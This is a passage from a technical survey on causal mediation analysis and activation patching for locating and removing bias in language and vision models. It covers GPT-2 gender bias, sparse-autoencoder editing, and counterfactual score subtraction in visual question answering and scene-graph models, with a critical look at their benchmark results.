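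We can force any combination of input and internal state, but some combinations never arise from a real input, and we may learn little about normal use from how the network behaves on them. The altered input may also differ from the original in more ways than we intended. An average effect depends on which inputs we average over. Even when a component has a large effect, we still have to interpret it, and the interpretation depends on how we chose the components.

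Patching also requires access to the network's internals. Dobriban (2025), in *Statistical Methods in Generative AI*, notes that the most powerful generative models are closed and that outsiders can only query them. Most published experiments therefore use smaller, open models.

### Gender bias in GPT-2

Vig and colleagues started from sentences such as "The nurse said that". Their measure of bias is the probability that the model continues against the stereotype, divided by the probability that it continues with the stereotype:

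Y = P(he) / P(she)

For a stereotypically male profession, the two pronouns swap places in the ratio. A Y below 1 means the model favours the stereotypical pronoun, and an unbiased model would score 1. In the worked example, "he" had a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, so Y was about 0.14.

The treatment, which they call *set-gender*, replaces the profession with a word of the opposite gender to the stereotype. "The nurse said that" becomes "The man said that". The probability of "he" rose to 31.5% and that of "she" fell to 2.4%, which makes Y about 13.1. The effects are the standard ones divided by the starting value, then averaged over sentences:

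TE = E[Y(1, M(1)) / Y(0, M(0)) − 1]

NDE = E[Y(1, M(0)) / Y(0, M(0)) − 1]

NIE = E[Y(0, M(1)) / Y(0, M(0)) − 1]

For the nurse sentence, the total effect is 13.1 / 0.14 − 1, or about 92.6. To find the indirect effect through one neuron, Vig and colleagues kept the word "nurse" in the sentence but set that neuron to the value it has when the word is "man".

The total effect combines a stereotype about nurses with the ordinary knowledge that a man is "he", so a large effect does not necessarily mean a large bias. For a model with no stereotype about nurses, Y would start at 1. If that model still followed "The man said that" with "he" 13.1 times as often as "she", its total effect would be 12.1. The neurons that carry the effect may therefore be ones the model needs. The measure does pick up stereotypes to some extent, since across the models the logarithm of the effect had a correlation of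 0.35 to 0.45 with people's ratings of how gendered each profession is.

The neuron experiments combined 17 sentence templates with 169 professions. For attention heads, Vig and colleagues used sentences from two existing datasets, Winobias and Winogender. One example is "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she", which could continue with "was caring" (the nurse) or "was screaming" (the farmer). In these sentences, the treatment changes only "she" to "he", a cleaner change than replacing a profession.

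| Model | Parameters | TE, Winobias | TE, professions | Sum of single-neuron NIEs, professions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, untrained | 117 million | 0.07 | 0.12 | not given |
| DistilGPT-2 | 82 million | 0.12 | 130.9 | 6.8 |
| GPT-2 small | 117 million | 0.25 | 112.3 | 4.0 |
| GPT-2 medium | 345 million | 0.77 | 116.0 | 3.5 |
| GPT-2 large | 774 million | 0.75 | 96.9 | 2.1 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1.56 billion | 1.05 | 225.2 | 2.9 |

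The untrained model shows almost no effect, so the effect comes from training. On Winobias, the effect mostly grows with model size, but this result leaves out the sentences with a negative total effect and the weakest quarter of the others. With all sentences included, the effect falls from 0.25 to 0.12 in GPT-2 small and from 0.12 to 0.01 in DistilGPT-2.

A few components produced most of the effect. In GPT-2 small, patching 10 attention heads had as much effect as patching all 144, and the first six that the search selected were in layers 4 and 5. One of the strongest heads linked the pronoun directly to the stereotypical person in the sentence. About 4% of the neurons had as much effect as all of them, and more than half of those were in the word embeddings or the first hidden layer.

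Patching all the attention heads together had nearly the same effect as the sum of their separate effects, with a gap of at most 11.3%. For neurons in GPT-2 small, the separate effects added up to 4.0, while patching them all together gave 112.3, so a neuron can have little effect on its own and still matter a great deal in combination. The finding that direct and indirect effects roughly add up to the total is informative only for heads, because when the mediator is every neuron at the profession word, no direct path remains and the sum is exact by construction.

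The patterns for attention heads also appeared in two other models that predict the next word, Transformer-XL and XLNet. Results for BERT and similar models, which fill in missing words, were mixed and depended on how Vig and colleagues scored the possible continuations.

### Testing debiasing methods and an object detector

In *What Changed?*, Jeoung and Diesner (2022) used the same approach to study two debiasing methods in GPT-2 small. One method retrains the model on text with the gendered words swapped. The other increases *dropout*, the random switching-off of units during training. The total effect fell from 2.87 to 2.05 with swapped words and to 1.86 with dropout. The neurons whose behaviour changed most were in the first two layers.

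But training the original model to detect toxic comments, without any debiasing, reduced the total effect to 0.12. Jeoung and Diesner suggest that this kind of training may itself remove bias. The effect may also have fallen because the model became worse at predicting pronouns, since a model that no longer links "man" with "he" would have a low total effect too. The figures also need some caution, because the original model's effect is 3.96 for male professions and 30.23 for female ones, and it is hard to see how its overall effect could be lower than both.

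Other tests of bias gave different results from the total effect. Dropout reduced the total effect more than swapping words did, but slightly worsened GPT-2's score on CrowS-Pairs, which compares stereotypical and anti-stereotypical sentences. On one test of associations with male and female names, both methods raised the measured bias from about zero to more than 0.8. Jeoung and Diesner recommend using more than one measure.

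In *Images Speak Louder than Words*, Weng, Gao and colleagues (2024) applied the analysis to GLIP, a model that finds objects in photographs from a written list of categories. For each type of object, they compared how often GLIP reported one that was not there in photographs of men and in photographs of women, then added up the differences. GLIP tended to wrongly report pets and furniture in photographs of women and vehicles in photographs of men. The total was 1.434 on the MSCOCO dataset. Comparing randomly split groups of the photographs of men gave 0.278, and doing the same with those of women gave 0.359, so chance accounts for some of the score but far from all of it.

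Masking the people in the photographs reduced the score by 33%, while replacing "man" and "woman" in the text with "person" reduced it by 15%. Patching the attention heads of the image encoder had about 53% of the effect of masking. Weng and colleagues conclude that images contribute more to the bias than text. This is plausible for GLIP, but the text was only a list of categories, and masking a person removes their clothes and posture as well as their gender.

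They then used the result to decide where to intervene. They detected each face, replaced it with a standard face of the other gender, and averaged the image features from the two versions. This reduced the bias score by 22% on MSCOCO and 9% on a second dataset, PASCAL-Sentence. The equivalent change to the text reduced it by 8% and 1%. The change to the images lowered detection accuracy from 46.6 to 46.2 on MSCOCO, and the change to the text did not affect it.

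### From locating a bias to editing it out

Neurons are awkward to edit because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, instead used *sparse autoencoders*. These are separate networks that learn to rewrite an internal state x as a combination of a few directions from a large dictionary:

x = Σ f_i(x) v_i + b + ε(x)

Each v_i is a learned feature, f_i(x) is how strongly that feature is active, b is a constant, and ε(x) is the part the autoencoder does not reconstruct, which accounted for 1 to 15% of the variance. People rated these features as much easier to interpret than neurons.

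Patching every feature separately would take too long, so Marks and colleagues estimated the effects from gradients:

indirect effect ≈ (gradient of the output measure with respect to the feature) × (patched value − original value)

A straight-line approximation estimates the effect of every feature at once, using two forward passes and one backward pass. Its estimates were too low in the earliest layers, so a slower version took gradients at ten points between the original and patched values. When there was no second input to compare with, the patched value was set to zero.

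In their editing method, SHIFT, the researchers find the features that most affect a classifier's accuracy, inspect each one by hand, and set to zero those they judge irrelevant to the task. They can then retrain the classifier on the original data. They tested SHIFT on a classifier that used short biographies to distinguish professors from nurses and was built on the 70-million-parameter model Pythia-70M. Every professor in the training data was a man and every nurse was a woman. The test data contained equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses.

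This is a complete failure of positivity. The training data contains no male nurses or female professors, so reweighting it cannot separate profession from gender. SHIFT gets the missing information from a person's judgement of what each feature means. Marks and colleagues found 67 features that mattered to the classifier and judged 55 of them irrelevant to the profession, including one that promoted words associated with women.

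| Method | Accuracy for profession (%) | Agreement with gender (%) | Accuracy in the worst group (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 |
| Concept bottleneck probing, an earlier method | 83.3 | 60.1 | 67.7 |
| SHIFT | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 |
| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 |
| 55 neurons chosen with the balanced data | 75.5 | 73.2 | 41.5 |
| 55 features chosen with the balanced data | 88.5 | 54.3 | 62.9 |
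| Classifier trained on balanced data | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 |

Agreement of 50% means the prediction is unrelated to gender. With retraining, SHIFT came close to a classifier trained on balanced data. The 55 features people chose worked at least as well as 55 chosen by their measured effect on gender predictions. Removing neurons was much less effective, even with the advantage of the balanced data.

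The result is impressive given the uninformative training data, but it comes from one small model, two professions and a bias that people recognise easily. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) repeated the experiment with autoencoders trained to capture rarer concepts and reported a further improvement. However, it replaced human judgement with an automatic search that ranked features by their effect on gender predictions in the balanced data, so it needed the labels that SHIFT was designed to do without.

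### When later layers compensate

Removing a component can also change what the rest of the network does. McGrath and colleagues studied this in a 7-billion-parameter language model, using 1,209 prompts about facts, such as which sport a player was known for. They took one layer's output as the treatment and the later layers as mediators. For the direct effect, they calculated what the layer itself added to the score of the most likely next word. For the total effect, they replaced the layer's output with its output on a different prompt and let the later layers respond.

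In most layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, even though removing a layer should also disrupt the layers that depend on it. When an attention layer was removed, a later attention layer often contributed more than before. Some late feed-forward layers, which normally lower the score of the leading word, also lowered it less. In the middle of the network, these responses together restored about 70% of the lost score. This model had been trained without dropout, which other researchers had suspected of teaching networks to compensate in this way.

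McGrath and colleagues illustrate this "Hydra effect" with a very small model:

y = x + f(x, u)

Normally x equals the input u and the backup f is zero. If x takes any other value, f becomes u. Setting x to zero therefore leaves the output y equal to u, so the total effect is zero, even though x supplied all of y before the intervention.

If networks compensate for lost stereotypes as they do for lost facts, switching off one biased component will achieve less than its direct effect suggests, and a component with a small total effect may still be the one that normally carries the bias. McGrath and colleagues did not test stereotypes, so this is only a possibility. They also point out that the compensation was incomplete, so removing components is still informative. The most practical safeguard is to judge an edit by the behaviour of the edited model. SHIFT's 54.0% agreement with gender, for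 example, already includes any compensation.

Researchers can also patch several components at once, but there are more than 700 trillion ways to choose 10 of the 144 heads in GPT-2 small. Instead of trying each combination, Yan, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-component Causal Tracing in Large Language Models*, give each component a number between 0, which leaves its state unchanged, and 1, which replaces it with the state from the altered input. Gradient descent adjusts all the numbers together to maximise the effect on the bias measure, while a penalty pushes most of them to 0 and the rest to 1.

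Selecting attention heads jointly made only a modest difference in GPT-2. When 10% of the heads in GPT-2 medium were selected on Winogender, the joint search reached an effect of 0.203, compared with 0.191 for the heads that scored highest individually. A *greedy* search, which adds the best remaining head at each step, reached 0.208 but took almost six hours instead of 94 seconds. The small differences in effect fit the earlier finding that heads in GPT-2 act fairly independently.

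The difference was much larger in Llama-3.2-1B, a newer model. With 40% of the heads on Winobias, the joint search reached an effect of 2.747 and the individual ranking 0.415. On Winogender, adding more heads from the individual ranking reduced the effect, from 0.450 with 10% of the heads to 0.366 with 40%. For neurons, too, Yan and colleagues found much larger effects than the individual ranking did. Ranking components one at a time is therefore not reliable in general. But a search for the largest effect may favour combinations of states that never occur in normal use, so the set it finds is not necessarily the one that produces the bias.

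### Can the topic of a conversation confound the result?

Political conversations turn toxic more often than most. A unit that responds to politics will therefore be active during many toxic answers, whether or not it helps to cause them. Fotouhi, Bahadori and colleagues (2024) argue in *Removing Spurious Correlation from Neural Network Interpretations* that existing methods for locating harmful behaviour, including activation patching, do not account for this problem. In their causal graph, the topic influences both the prompt and the toxicity of the answer.

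Researchers gave prompts from a toxicity dataset to two language models, Bloomz and Phi-3-mini, and sorted the prompts into three topics. They then weighted the examples so that topic and prompt were no longer related, and estimated how much of the effect on toxicity passed through each feed-forward layer. After the adjustment, the estimated effect was spread more evenly across the layers, especially in Bloomz. This weakens the case for fixing toxicity by editing a few layers.

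The objection applies less to patching than Fotouhi and colleagues suggest. A language model receives only the prompt, so the topic cannot affect the answer by any other route, and rerunning the same prompt with one component changed leaves the topic as it was. Their own method is open to confounding because it estimates effects from ordinary runs, without intervening on the network. This avoids unnatural internal states but brings back the positivity problem. The prompt determines the state of each layer, so most combinations of prompt and state never occur. Fotouhi and colleagues acknowledge this and compress prompts and states to 25 dimensions each to reduce the problem.

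Patching can still give misleading results if the two inputs differ in topic as well as toxicity. The effect is then real, but part of it is due to the topic. Replacing "nurse" with "man" has the same weakness, because it removes the profession along with the stereotype. A better test would compare a hostile political prompt with a polite one on the same subject. Fotouhi and colleagues had also not yet switched off the layers they identified to see whether the answers became less toxic.

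## How is a biased effect subtracted from a prediction?

Editing a network's internals requires finding the components that carry the bias. Two methods from 2020 instead train on the biased data as usual and correct the predictions afterwards. They compute the model's scores once with all the evidence and once with the useful evidence blanked out, then subtract the second set from the first. This should remove whatever the model would have predicted from the bias alone.

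### Three branches and a blank

Niu and colleagues' design graph for visual question answering has four variables: the question Q, the image V, the answer A, and the knowledge K that the network extracts from the question and image together. Arrows run from Q and V to K, and from Q, V and K to A. The direct arrow from Q to A represents the language bias.

A separate branch of the network computes each arrow into A and scores every candidate answer:

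z_q = F_Q(q), from the question alone

z_v = F_V(v), from the image alone

z_k = F_VQ(v, q), from both

F_VQ can be any ordinary model for the task. A *fusion rule* combines the three scores, and the better-performing of the two rules that Niu and colleagues tried is SUM:

h(z_q, z_v, z_k) = log σ(z_q + z_v + z_k)

Here σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) is the sigmoid function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1.

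Training minimises the sum of three cross-entropy losses, which grow as the correct answer's probability shrinks. One applies to the fused score, one to the question branch and one to the image branch. The combined branch learns only through the loss on the fused score. If the question branch already predicts "yellow" for bananas, learning the same shortcut in the combined branch reduces that loss by less.

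To measure the direct effect of the question, we need the scores the model would give if it had the question but neither the image nor the combined knowledge. A network can't process a missing input, so Niu and colleagues replace the missing scores with a learned constant c. It is the same for every answer, on the assumption that a model with no information would guess at random. The prediction is the answer with the largest TIE:

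TIE = TE − NDE = h(z_q, z_v, z_k) − h(z_q, c, c)

Both TE and NDE also subtract the score with everything blank, h(c, c, c), so it cancels.

This differs slightly from the textbook TIE because the second term blanks the image as well as K, so any direct effect of the image on the answer remains in the result. Niu and colleagues treat the image branch as optional, depending on the assumed causal graph, and the difference disappears without it.

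### The banana example in numbers

Suppose the photograph shows green bananas and the branches give these invented scores:

| Score | Yellow | Green |
|---|---|---|
| Question alone, z_q | 2 | 0 |
| Image alone, z_v | 0 | 0 |
| Combined, z_k | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Sum | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| Fused score, log σ(sum) | −0.079 | −0.201 |

The ordinary prediction is yellow, even though the combined branch favours green. Now set c to 0, so that only the question scores remain in the second term:

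TIE(yellow) = log σ(2.5) − log σ(2) = −0.079 + 0.127 ≈ 0.05

TIE(green) = log σ(1.5) − log σ(0) = −0.201 + 0.693 ≈ 0.49

The answer changes to green. The question had already brought yellow's score close to the maximum of zero, so the picture could raise yellow's score only a little but green's much more.

The result depends on c:

| c | TIE, yellow | TIE, green | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very negative | −2.08 − 2c | −0.20 − 2c | Green |
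| 0 | 0.05 | 0.49 | Green |
| About 0.94 | −0.06 | −0.06 | Tie |
| 2 | −0.08 | −0.18 | Yellow |
| Very large | −0.08 | −0.20 | Yellow |

Niu and colleagues argue that the bias survives both when c is very large and when it is very negative. They are right about large values, because log σ(z_q + 2c) approaches zero for every answer and the subtraction removes nothing. They are wrong about very negative values, where they treat this term as the same constant for every answer. As c falls, log σ(z_q + 2c) approaches z_q + 2c. The 2c is the same for every answer, but the question score z_q is 2 for yellow and 0 for green. A very negative c therefore subtracts the question score in full, and green wins by a wider margin than it does at c = 0.

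Niu and colleagues choose c by minimising a separate loss that updates only c. This loss makes the answer probabilities from h(z_q, c, c) as similar as possible to those from the full model, so that neither term dominates the subtraction. In the banana example, which has only two answers, c would settle at about 0.94, where the two sets of probabilities are identical and the subtraction produces a tie. In practice, the same c is used for every question and thousands of possible answers, so an exact match is not generally possible. But c is still a tuning parameter, and the loss used to choose it does not estimate what the model would do without an image.

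### Does the question still provide useful context?

Niu and colleagues prefer the TIE to the NIE because they want to keep the question as context, and the NIE blanks the question as well. Under SUM, however, raising an answer's question score z_q lowers its TIE if z_v + z_k is above 2c, and raises it only if z_v + z_k is below 2c.

Consider a third answer, "ripe", which is not a colour. Suppose the question branch gives it −5, the image branch 0 and the combined branch 0.6. The full model would almost never choose it. But with c = 0, its TIE is

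log σ(−4.4) − log σ(−5) = −4.41 + 5.01 ≈ 0.59

"Ripe" therefore scores higher than "green", partly because the question branch gave it such a low probability. With c = 0.5, the TIE of "ripe" drops to −0.39, while those of "green" and "yellow" are 0.11 and −0.03, so "green" scores highest again. With these three answers, the method gets the colour right only when c is between about 0.10 and 0.94.

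The combined branch also receives the question and, if well trained, might give "ripe" a much lower score. The useful context would then come from the combined branch, not from leaving z_q in the formula. Training also puts less pressure on the combined branch to rule out answers that the question branch already rules out.

### Subtracting the object classes from a scene graph

Tang and colleagues faced a similar problem when labelling relationships between objects. Given a dog and a surfboard, a biased model tends to choose "on" even when the picture shows the dog standing. In their graph, the treatment X is the visual features of the two objects, and the mediator Z is the pair of object classes the model infers from those features. The outcome Y is a set of scores for the possible relationships. The image affects the features and also affects Y directly, through the region that contains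 both objects.

The model trains on the biased data in the usual way. Extra losses on the separate branches stop any one of them, especially the one for object classes, from dominating the scores. At test time, the method needs two sets of scores:

1. Compute the relationship scores normally, with features x and classes z.
2. Replace the features with their average over the training set, x̄, but keep the classes z and the image region as they were. Compute the scores again.
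3. Subtract the second set from the first and choose the relationship with the highest result.

In symbols,

TDE = Y(x, z) − Y(x̄, z)

The second run shows what the model would guess from a dog, a surfboard and their surroundings without seeing what these particular objects look like. Tang and colleagues hoped that details such as the dog's straight legs would then favour "standing on" over "sitting on". They replaced the features with the training average, which worked slightly better than zeros. The treatment is therefore measured against an average pair of objects rather than against no objects.

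Their SUM rule adds the contributions without a sigmoid. Write x′ for the processed features of the two objects, v′ for those of the image region and z′ for the scores from the object classes. Then

Y = W_x x′ + W_v v′ + z′

TDE = W_x x′ − W_x x̄′

The last two terms of Y cancel in the subtraction. Suppose the classes add 3 to the score for "on" and 1 to the score for "standing on", the actual features add 0.5 and 1.5, average features would add 0.4 and 0.1, and the image region adds nothing. The ordinary scores are 3.5 and 2.5, so the model chooses "on". The TDE scores are 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1 and 1.5 − 0.1 = 1.4, so it chooses "standing on".

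This removes the harmful preference for common labels, but it also removes the useful part of the class scores. For a dog and a surfboard, the class score for "wearing" could be −4 or −400 and the TDE would be the same. Under SUM, any remaining context must come from the object features. They can carry context because a dog's features reveal that it is a dog, and because in MOTIFS, one of the three models tested, the step that processes the features also receives the classes.

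Tang and colleagues also used a second rule, GATE, in which context has a clearer role:

Y = W_r x′ · σ(W_x x′ + W_v v′ + z′)

Here the classes help to set a gate between 0 and 1 that multiplies the feature scores, so subtracting the second run no longer cancels z′. If the classes make a relationship very implausible, the gate is close to 0 in both runs and so is the TDE, whatever the feature scores are.

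In one test, the benchmark supplies the correct object classes. The features no longer determine the classes, so the classes are not a mediator. The TDE formula still applies because it holds the classes at their actual values. For a single image, the TDE is the controlled direct effect at those values.

### Why one method keeps the TIE and the other the TDE

The two methods have the unwanted influence on different paths:

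| | Visual question answering | Scene graphs |
|---|---|---|
| Unwanted influence | Question to answer, the direct path | Object classes to relationship, the path through the mediator |
| Blanked in the second run | Image and combined knowledge | Object features |
| Kept in the second run | Question | Object classes and image region |
| Effect used for prediction | TIE | TDE |
| Context meant to survive | The kind of answer the question calls for | The relationships that suit the objects and scene |

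In both cases, the first term is the ordinary prediction and the second is a prediction from the suspected bias. *Supplementary Material for "Unbiased Scene Graph Generation from Biased Training"* (Tang, Niu and colleagues, 2020) recommends measuring the effect of interest with everything else at its real value, which gives the TDE for a direct path and the TIE for an indirect one.

If features and classes contribute separately under the SUM rule, the TDE and the NDE are the same, because the direct effect is W_x x′ − W_x x̄′ whichever classes we hold fixed. The rule for questions and images is also called SUM, but it passes the total through a log-sigmoid, so the TIE and the NIE can rank the answers differently.

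### Two earlier methods that turn out to use the NIE

Before either causal method appeared, other researchers had tried to remove language bias by training a question-only branch and discarding it at test time. In RUBi, Cadene and colleagues pass the question branch's output through a sigmoid and multiply the main model's scores by the result:

h(z_q, z_k) = z_k · σ(z_q)

They explained the multiplication as a way of adjusting the loss. In their illustration, it reduces the loss on a picture of yellow bananas from 0.22 to 0.06, since the question alone gives the right answer. It raises the loss on a picture of green bananas from 0.69 to 1.20. The main model therefore learns less from examples it could answer without looking at the picture and more from the others.

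Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019), in *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*, first train a model that can use only the bias, then train the main model together with it. If b is the biased model's vector of answer probabilities and p is the main model's, their *Learned-Mixin* method trains on

softmax(log p + g(x) log b)

where softmax turns scores into probabilities and g(x) is a learned weight that cannot be negative. At test time, they use p alone.

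The weight g can reduce the biased model's influence when that model is unreliable. Clark and colleagues tested this on a task with three classes by adding a token that usually revealed the correct class. In a fifth of the examples the token was random, and a second token, hidden from the biased model, marked those cases. With g fixed at 1, the main model overcompensated, giving the class suggested by a random token an average probability of 22.5%, compared with about 33% for an unbiased model. With a learned g, the average probability was 34.5%, because g fell to almost zero whenever the token was random.

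Niu and colleagues showed that discarding the question branch amounts to predicting with the NIE. They use the simpler graph without an image branch, and c again stands for a missing score. For RUBi,

NIE = h(c, z_k) − h(c, c) = z_k σ(c) − c σ(c) = σ(c)(z_k − c)

σ(c) is positive and c is the same for every answer, so the answer with the largest NIE is the one with the largest z_k. That is the answer RUBi gives after discarding its question branch.

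For Learned-Mixin, Niu and colleagues write the fusion rule with sigmoids:

h(z_q, z_k) = log σ(z_k) + g(k) log σ(z_q)

Let k* be the combined knowledge when the inputs are missing. Then

NIE = log σ(z_k) − log σ(c) + (g(k) − g(k*)) log σ(c)

Only the first term differs between answers, and it rises with z_k, so the ranking is again the same. The result also holds for Clark and colleagues' own formula. If the question is missing and b is uniform, g(x) log b adds the same amount to every answer, and the softmax cancels it. Each proof depends on giving every answer the same blank score. If c differed between yellow and green, discarding the branch and computing the NIE could give different answers.

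### Unification or relabelling?

The causal analysis did lead to something new. Niu and colleagues replaced RUBi's implicit NIE with the TIE:

TIE = z_k σ(z_q) − c σ(z_q) = (z_k − c) σ(z_q)

The causal reinterpretation of RUBi changes its prediction rule. The change requires one extra learned number and a few changed lines of code, and it made RUBi more accurate on VQA-CP v2. Niu, Tang and colleagues (2021) also built their own code on RUBi's.

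But the TIE can treat the question in opposite ways depending on the fusion rule, so knowing that a method uses it doesn't tell us how the question affects an answer's score. With c = 0, RUBi's formula gives green 0.75, yellow 0.44 and "ripe" 0.004. Under RUBi, a high question score helps an answer when z_k is above c, which is how useful context should work. Under SUM, it counts against an answer whose other evidence exceeds the blank level. The risk from c also reverses, since yellow wins under RUBi when c is below about −0.81 and under SUM when c is above 0.94.

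For Learned-Mixin, the TIE requires a value for g(k*), the weight the model would give the question if it had no combined knowledge. Niu and colleagues found that a suitable value could improve the method considerably, but their procedure for learning c failed to find one, and they left the problem open.

The equivalence with the NIE holds for any method that combines a biased branch with a main branch, as long as the fused score always rises with the main branch's score. When the biased branch is given the same blank score for every answer, only the main branch affects the ranking. Any such method therefore "uses the NIE" when it discards the biased branch, even if the main branch is biased too. Clark and colleagues found that their main model sometimes learned the bias itself and set g to zero, so they added a penalty to discourage this. In such a case, the NIE would still contain the bias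 even if we computed it exactly.

There is a purely statistical explanation of the subtraction as well. A softmax turns the full scores into probabilities p(a) and the scores from the blanked run into probabilities p₀(a). For any fusion rule,

TIE(a) = log p(a) − log p₀(a) + a constant shared by all answers

Choosing the largest TIE therefore means choosing the answer whose probability rises by the largest factor when the model gains access to the picture. If the two sets of probabilities were accurate estimates of p(a | v, q) and p(a | q), Bayes' rule would give

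p(a | v, q) / p(a | q) = p(v | a, q) / p(v | q)

The denominator on the right is the same for every answer, so the method would choose the answer that makes the picture most probable, as if all answers to that question were equally common. This rule is sensible when we no longer trust the frequencies in the training data, and it does not require a causal graph.

Clark and colleagues had already justified a simpler version of their method, with g fixed at 1, by assuming that the biased features are independent of the rest of the input given the correct answer. Distinguishing good bias from bad does not require causal theory either. *Learning to Model and Ignore Dataset Bias with Mixed Capacity Ensembles* (2020), a later paper by the same researchers, includes an extension for shallow patterns that correctly eliminate obviously wrong answers.

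The causal account therefore unifies the algebra and requires researchers to state which evidence they are blanking and what they are holding fixed. But the graph cannot guarantee that the question branch captures all of the language bias and nothing else, because that depends on what the branches learn during training.

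## What do the gains from subtraction show?

Subtracting one set of scores from another produced large gains on the benchmarks of 2020. We can credit the causal argument only if we know that the gains came from blocking the suspect path, because much cruder changes can also improve results on those benchmarks.

### Results on VQA-CP

Niu and colleagues got their best result on VQA-CP v2, a benchmark whose common answers differ between training and test, by using the SUM rule with the S-MRL base model. Overall accuracy rose from 38.46% to 55.05%. They made two changes, adding question and image branches during training and subtracting scores at test time, and the table shows their effects separately.

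| Accuracy on VQA-CP v2 (%) | All | Yes/no | Number | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S-MRL, published result | 38.46 | 42.85 | 12.81 | 43.20 |
| S-MRL, their own run | 37.09 | 41.39 | 12.46 | 41.60 |
| Extra branches in training, no subtraction | 48.27 | 74.60 | 20.96 | 41.96 |
| Extra branches and subtraction | 55.05 | 90.61 | 21.50 | 45.61 |

Accuracy on yes/no questions more than doubled, but accuracy on "other" questions, which include questions about the colour of bananas, rose by only 2.4 points over the published baseline. With UpDn as the base model, subtraction scored 44.97% on "other" questions. That is above the 41.72% Niu and colleagues got when they ran UpDn themselves, but below UpDn's published score of 46.05%.

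The extra branches also account for more of the improvement than subtraction does. They added 11 points to the researchers' own run of S-MRL, and subtraction added another 7. Switching RUBi from the NIE to the TIE raised its overall accuracy from 47.11% to 54.69%, but lowered its accuracy on "other" questions from 43.18% to 42.01%.

The result also depends heavily on the reference value. The 55.05% accuracy requires every answer to have the same blank score. When Niu and colleagues set the blank scores according to how common each answer was in training, accuracy was 38.06%, slightly below the published baseline. When they let the network learn a separate blank score for each answer, it was 27.52%. They argue that equal scores give a safe estimate of the language bias. But someone who can't see the picture might reasonably guess the most common answer, and causal theory does not rule out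 scores based on answer frequency. Each choice defines a different natural direct effect, and only equal scores improved on the baseline.

### Why guessing backwards works

VQA-CP sorts the questions in VQA v2 into 65 types by their first few words, groups them by type and answer, and assigns each group at random to the training or test set. An answer that is common for a type of question in training therefore tends to be rare in the test set, and vice versa.

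Teney, Kafle and colleagues (2020) showed in *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing* how easily a method can exploit this. One of their baselines ignores the picture and guesses at random, favouring answers that were rare for that type of question in training. It got 83.25% of yes/no questions right, more than any published method they compared. Another always discards the top answer of an ordinary UpDn model, which raised yes/no accuracy from 42.98% to 82.44%.

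Neither baseline is useful in practice. Teney and colleagues held out 8,000 questions from the training set to measure each model's accuracy when the common answers were the same as in training. Discarding the top answer reduced overall accuracy on these questions from 64.73% to 30.90%.

Researchers normally checked for such damage by retraining and testing their method on VQA v2. But VQA v2 pairs each question with two pictures that have different answers, so there is little bias for a method to invert. Teney and colleagues demonstrated this with a third baseline, which penalises a model for giving the right answer when it is given a random picture. This baseline scored 55.37% on the VQA-CP test. Its accuracy fell by more than 10 points on the held-out questions, but by less than 3 points after retraining on VQA v2.

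VQA-CP also has no official validation set, so most researchers chose their settings on the test set. This favours whichever settings best reverse the training frequencies, even if nobody intended to reverse them.

### Did Counterfactual VQA invert the answers?

Teney and colleagues did not test Niu and colleagues' method, so their results do not show that it works by inversion. But its largest gains are on the questions that are easiest to game, and its SUM formula can favour rare answers because a high question score can count against an answer. Suppose the picture supports "yes" and "no" equally, so that z_v + z_k is 1 for both, while the question branch gives "yes" a score of 2 and "no" a score of 0. With c = 0, the TIE is 0.08 for "yes" and 0.38 for "no", so the model picks "no" only because the question made it less likely.

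Niu and colleagues report in-domain scores in an appendix, which allows a rough comparison. (The two research groups may have held out different questions.)

| Model | Yes/no, VQA-CP test (%) | Yes/no, in-domain (%) | All questions, in-domain (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary UpDn | 42.98 | 79.45 | 64.73 |
| UpDn, top answer discarded | 82.44 | 44.12 | 30.90 |
| Random guesses from inverted frequencies | 83.25 | 55.36 | 24.35 |
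| UpDn, penalised on random pictures | 83.89 | 64.22 | 54.24 |
| Subtraction, SUM rule with S-MRL | 90.61 | 66.24 | 57.86 |
| Subtraction, Harmonic rule with UpDn | 74.81 | 79.09 | 65.47 |

The appendix appears to swap some figures between the other two versions of the method, so their in-domain scores are unreliable.

The SUM version scored 90.61% on yes/no questions when the usual answers in training were reversed in the test, but only 81.13% when Niu and colleagues trained and tested it on VQA v2, where the training data is representative. A model that had simply stopped relying on the question should do about equally well in both cases. I think inversion is the most likely explanation for part of the 90.61%, but probably not for all of it, because the score is also 7 points above what inverted guessing achieves.

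Harmonic, the other fusion rule, gives a less impressive but more convincing result. With UpDn it reached 49.74% overall on the VQA-CP test, 12 points above the researchers' own run of the base model, with no sign of lower in-domain accuracy. Subtraction contributed only 1.8 of those points, and the rest came from training with the extra branches. On "other" questions, subtraction added only 0.3 points.

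### Rare relationships in scene graphs

Tang and colleagues measured three kinds of recall. Ordinary recall at 50 is the share of annotated relationships that appear among the model's top 50 guesses for a picture. Mean recall is this share computed separately for each of the 50 relationship labels and then averaged, so "parked on" counts as much as "on". Zero-shot recall is computed only on object-relationship-object combinations that never occurred in training.

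The figures below are for the MOTIFS model with the SUM rule, when the benchmark supplies the correct object classes. Reweighting makes rare labels count for more during training.

| Method | Mean recall at 50 (%) | Zero-shot recall at 50 (%) | Ordinary recall at 50 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 14.6 | 10.9 | 66.0 |
| Reweighting | 20.0 | 0.7 | 57.0 |
| Subtraction, TE | 25.3 | 14.2 | 46.7 |
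| Subtraction, TDE | 25.5 | 14.4 | 46.2 |

Reweighting improved mean recall but almost eliminated correct answers on new combinations, whereas subtraction improved both. This difference supports Tang and colleagues' claim that subtraction preserves useful context that reweighting destroys.

It is less clear that the improvement came from removing the influence of the object classes. The TDE replaces only the features with an average, while the TE also replaces the classes. In the simple form of the SUM rule, the TE subtracts a fixed number from each relationship's score, whatever the objects are, and drops the contribution of the image region. The scores from the actual object classes remain. Yet the two methods scored within 0.2 points of each other on both mean and zero-shot recall. Most of the gain may therefore come from a general correction against common labels, which doesn't require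 a mediator.

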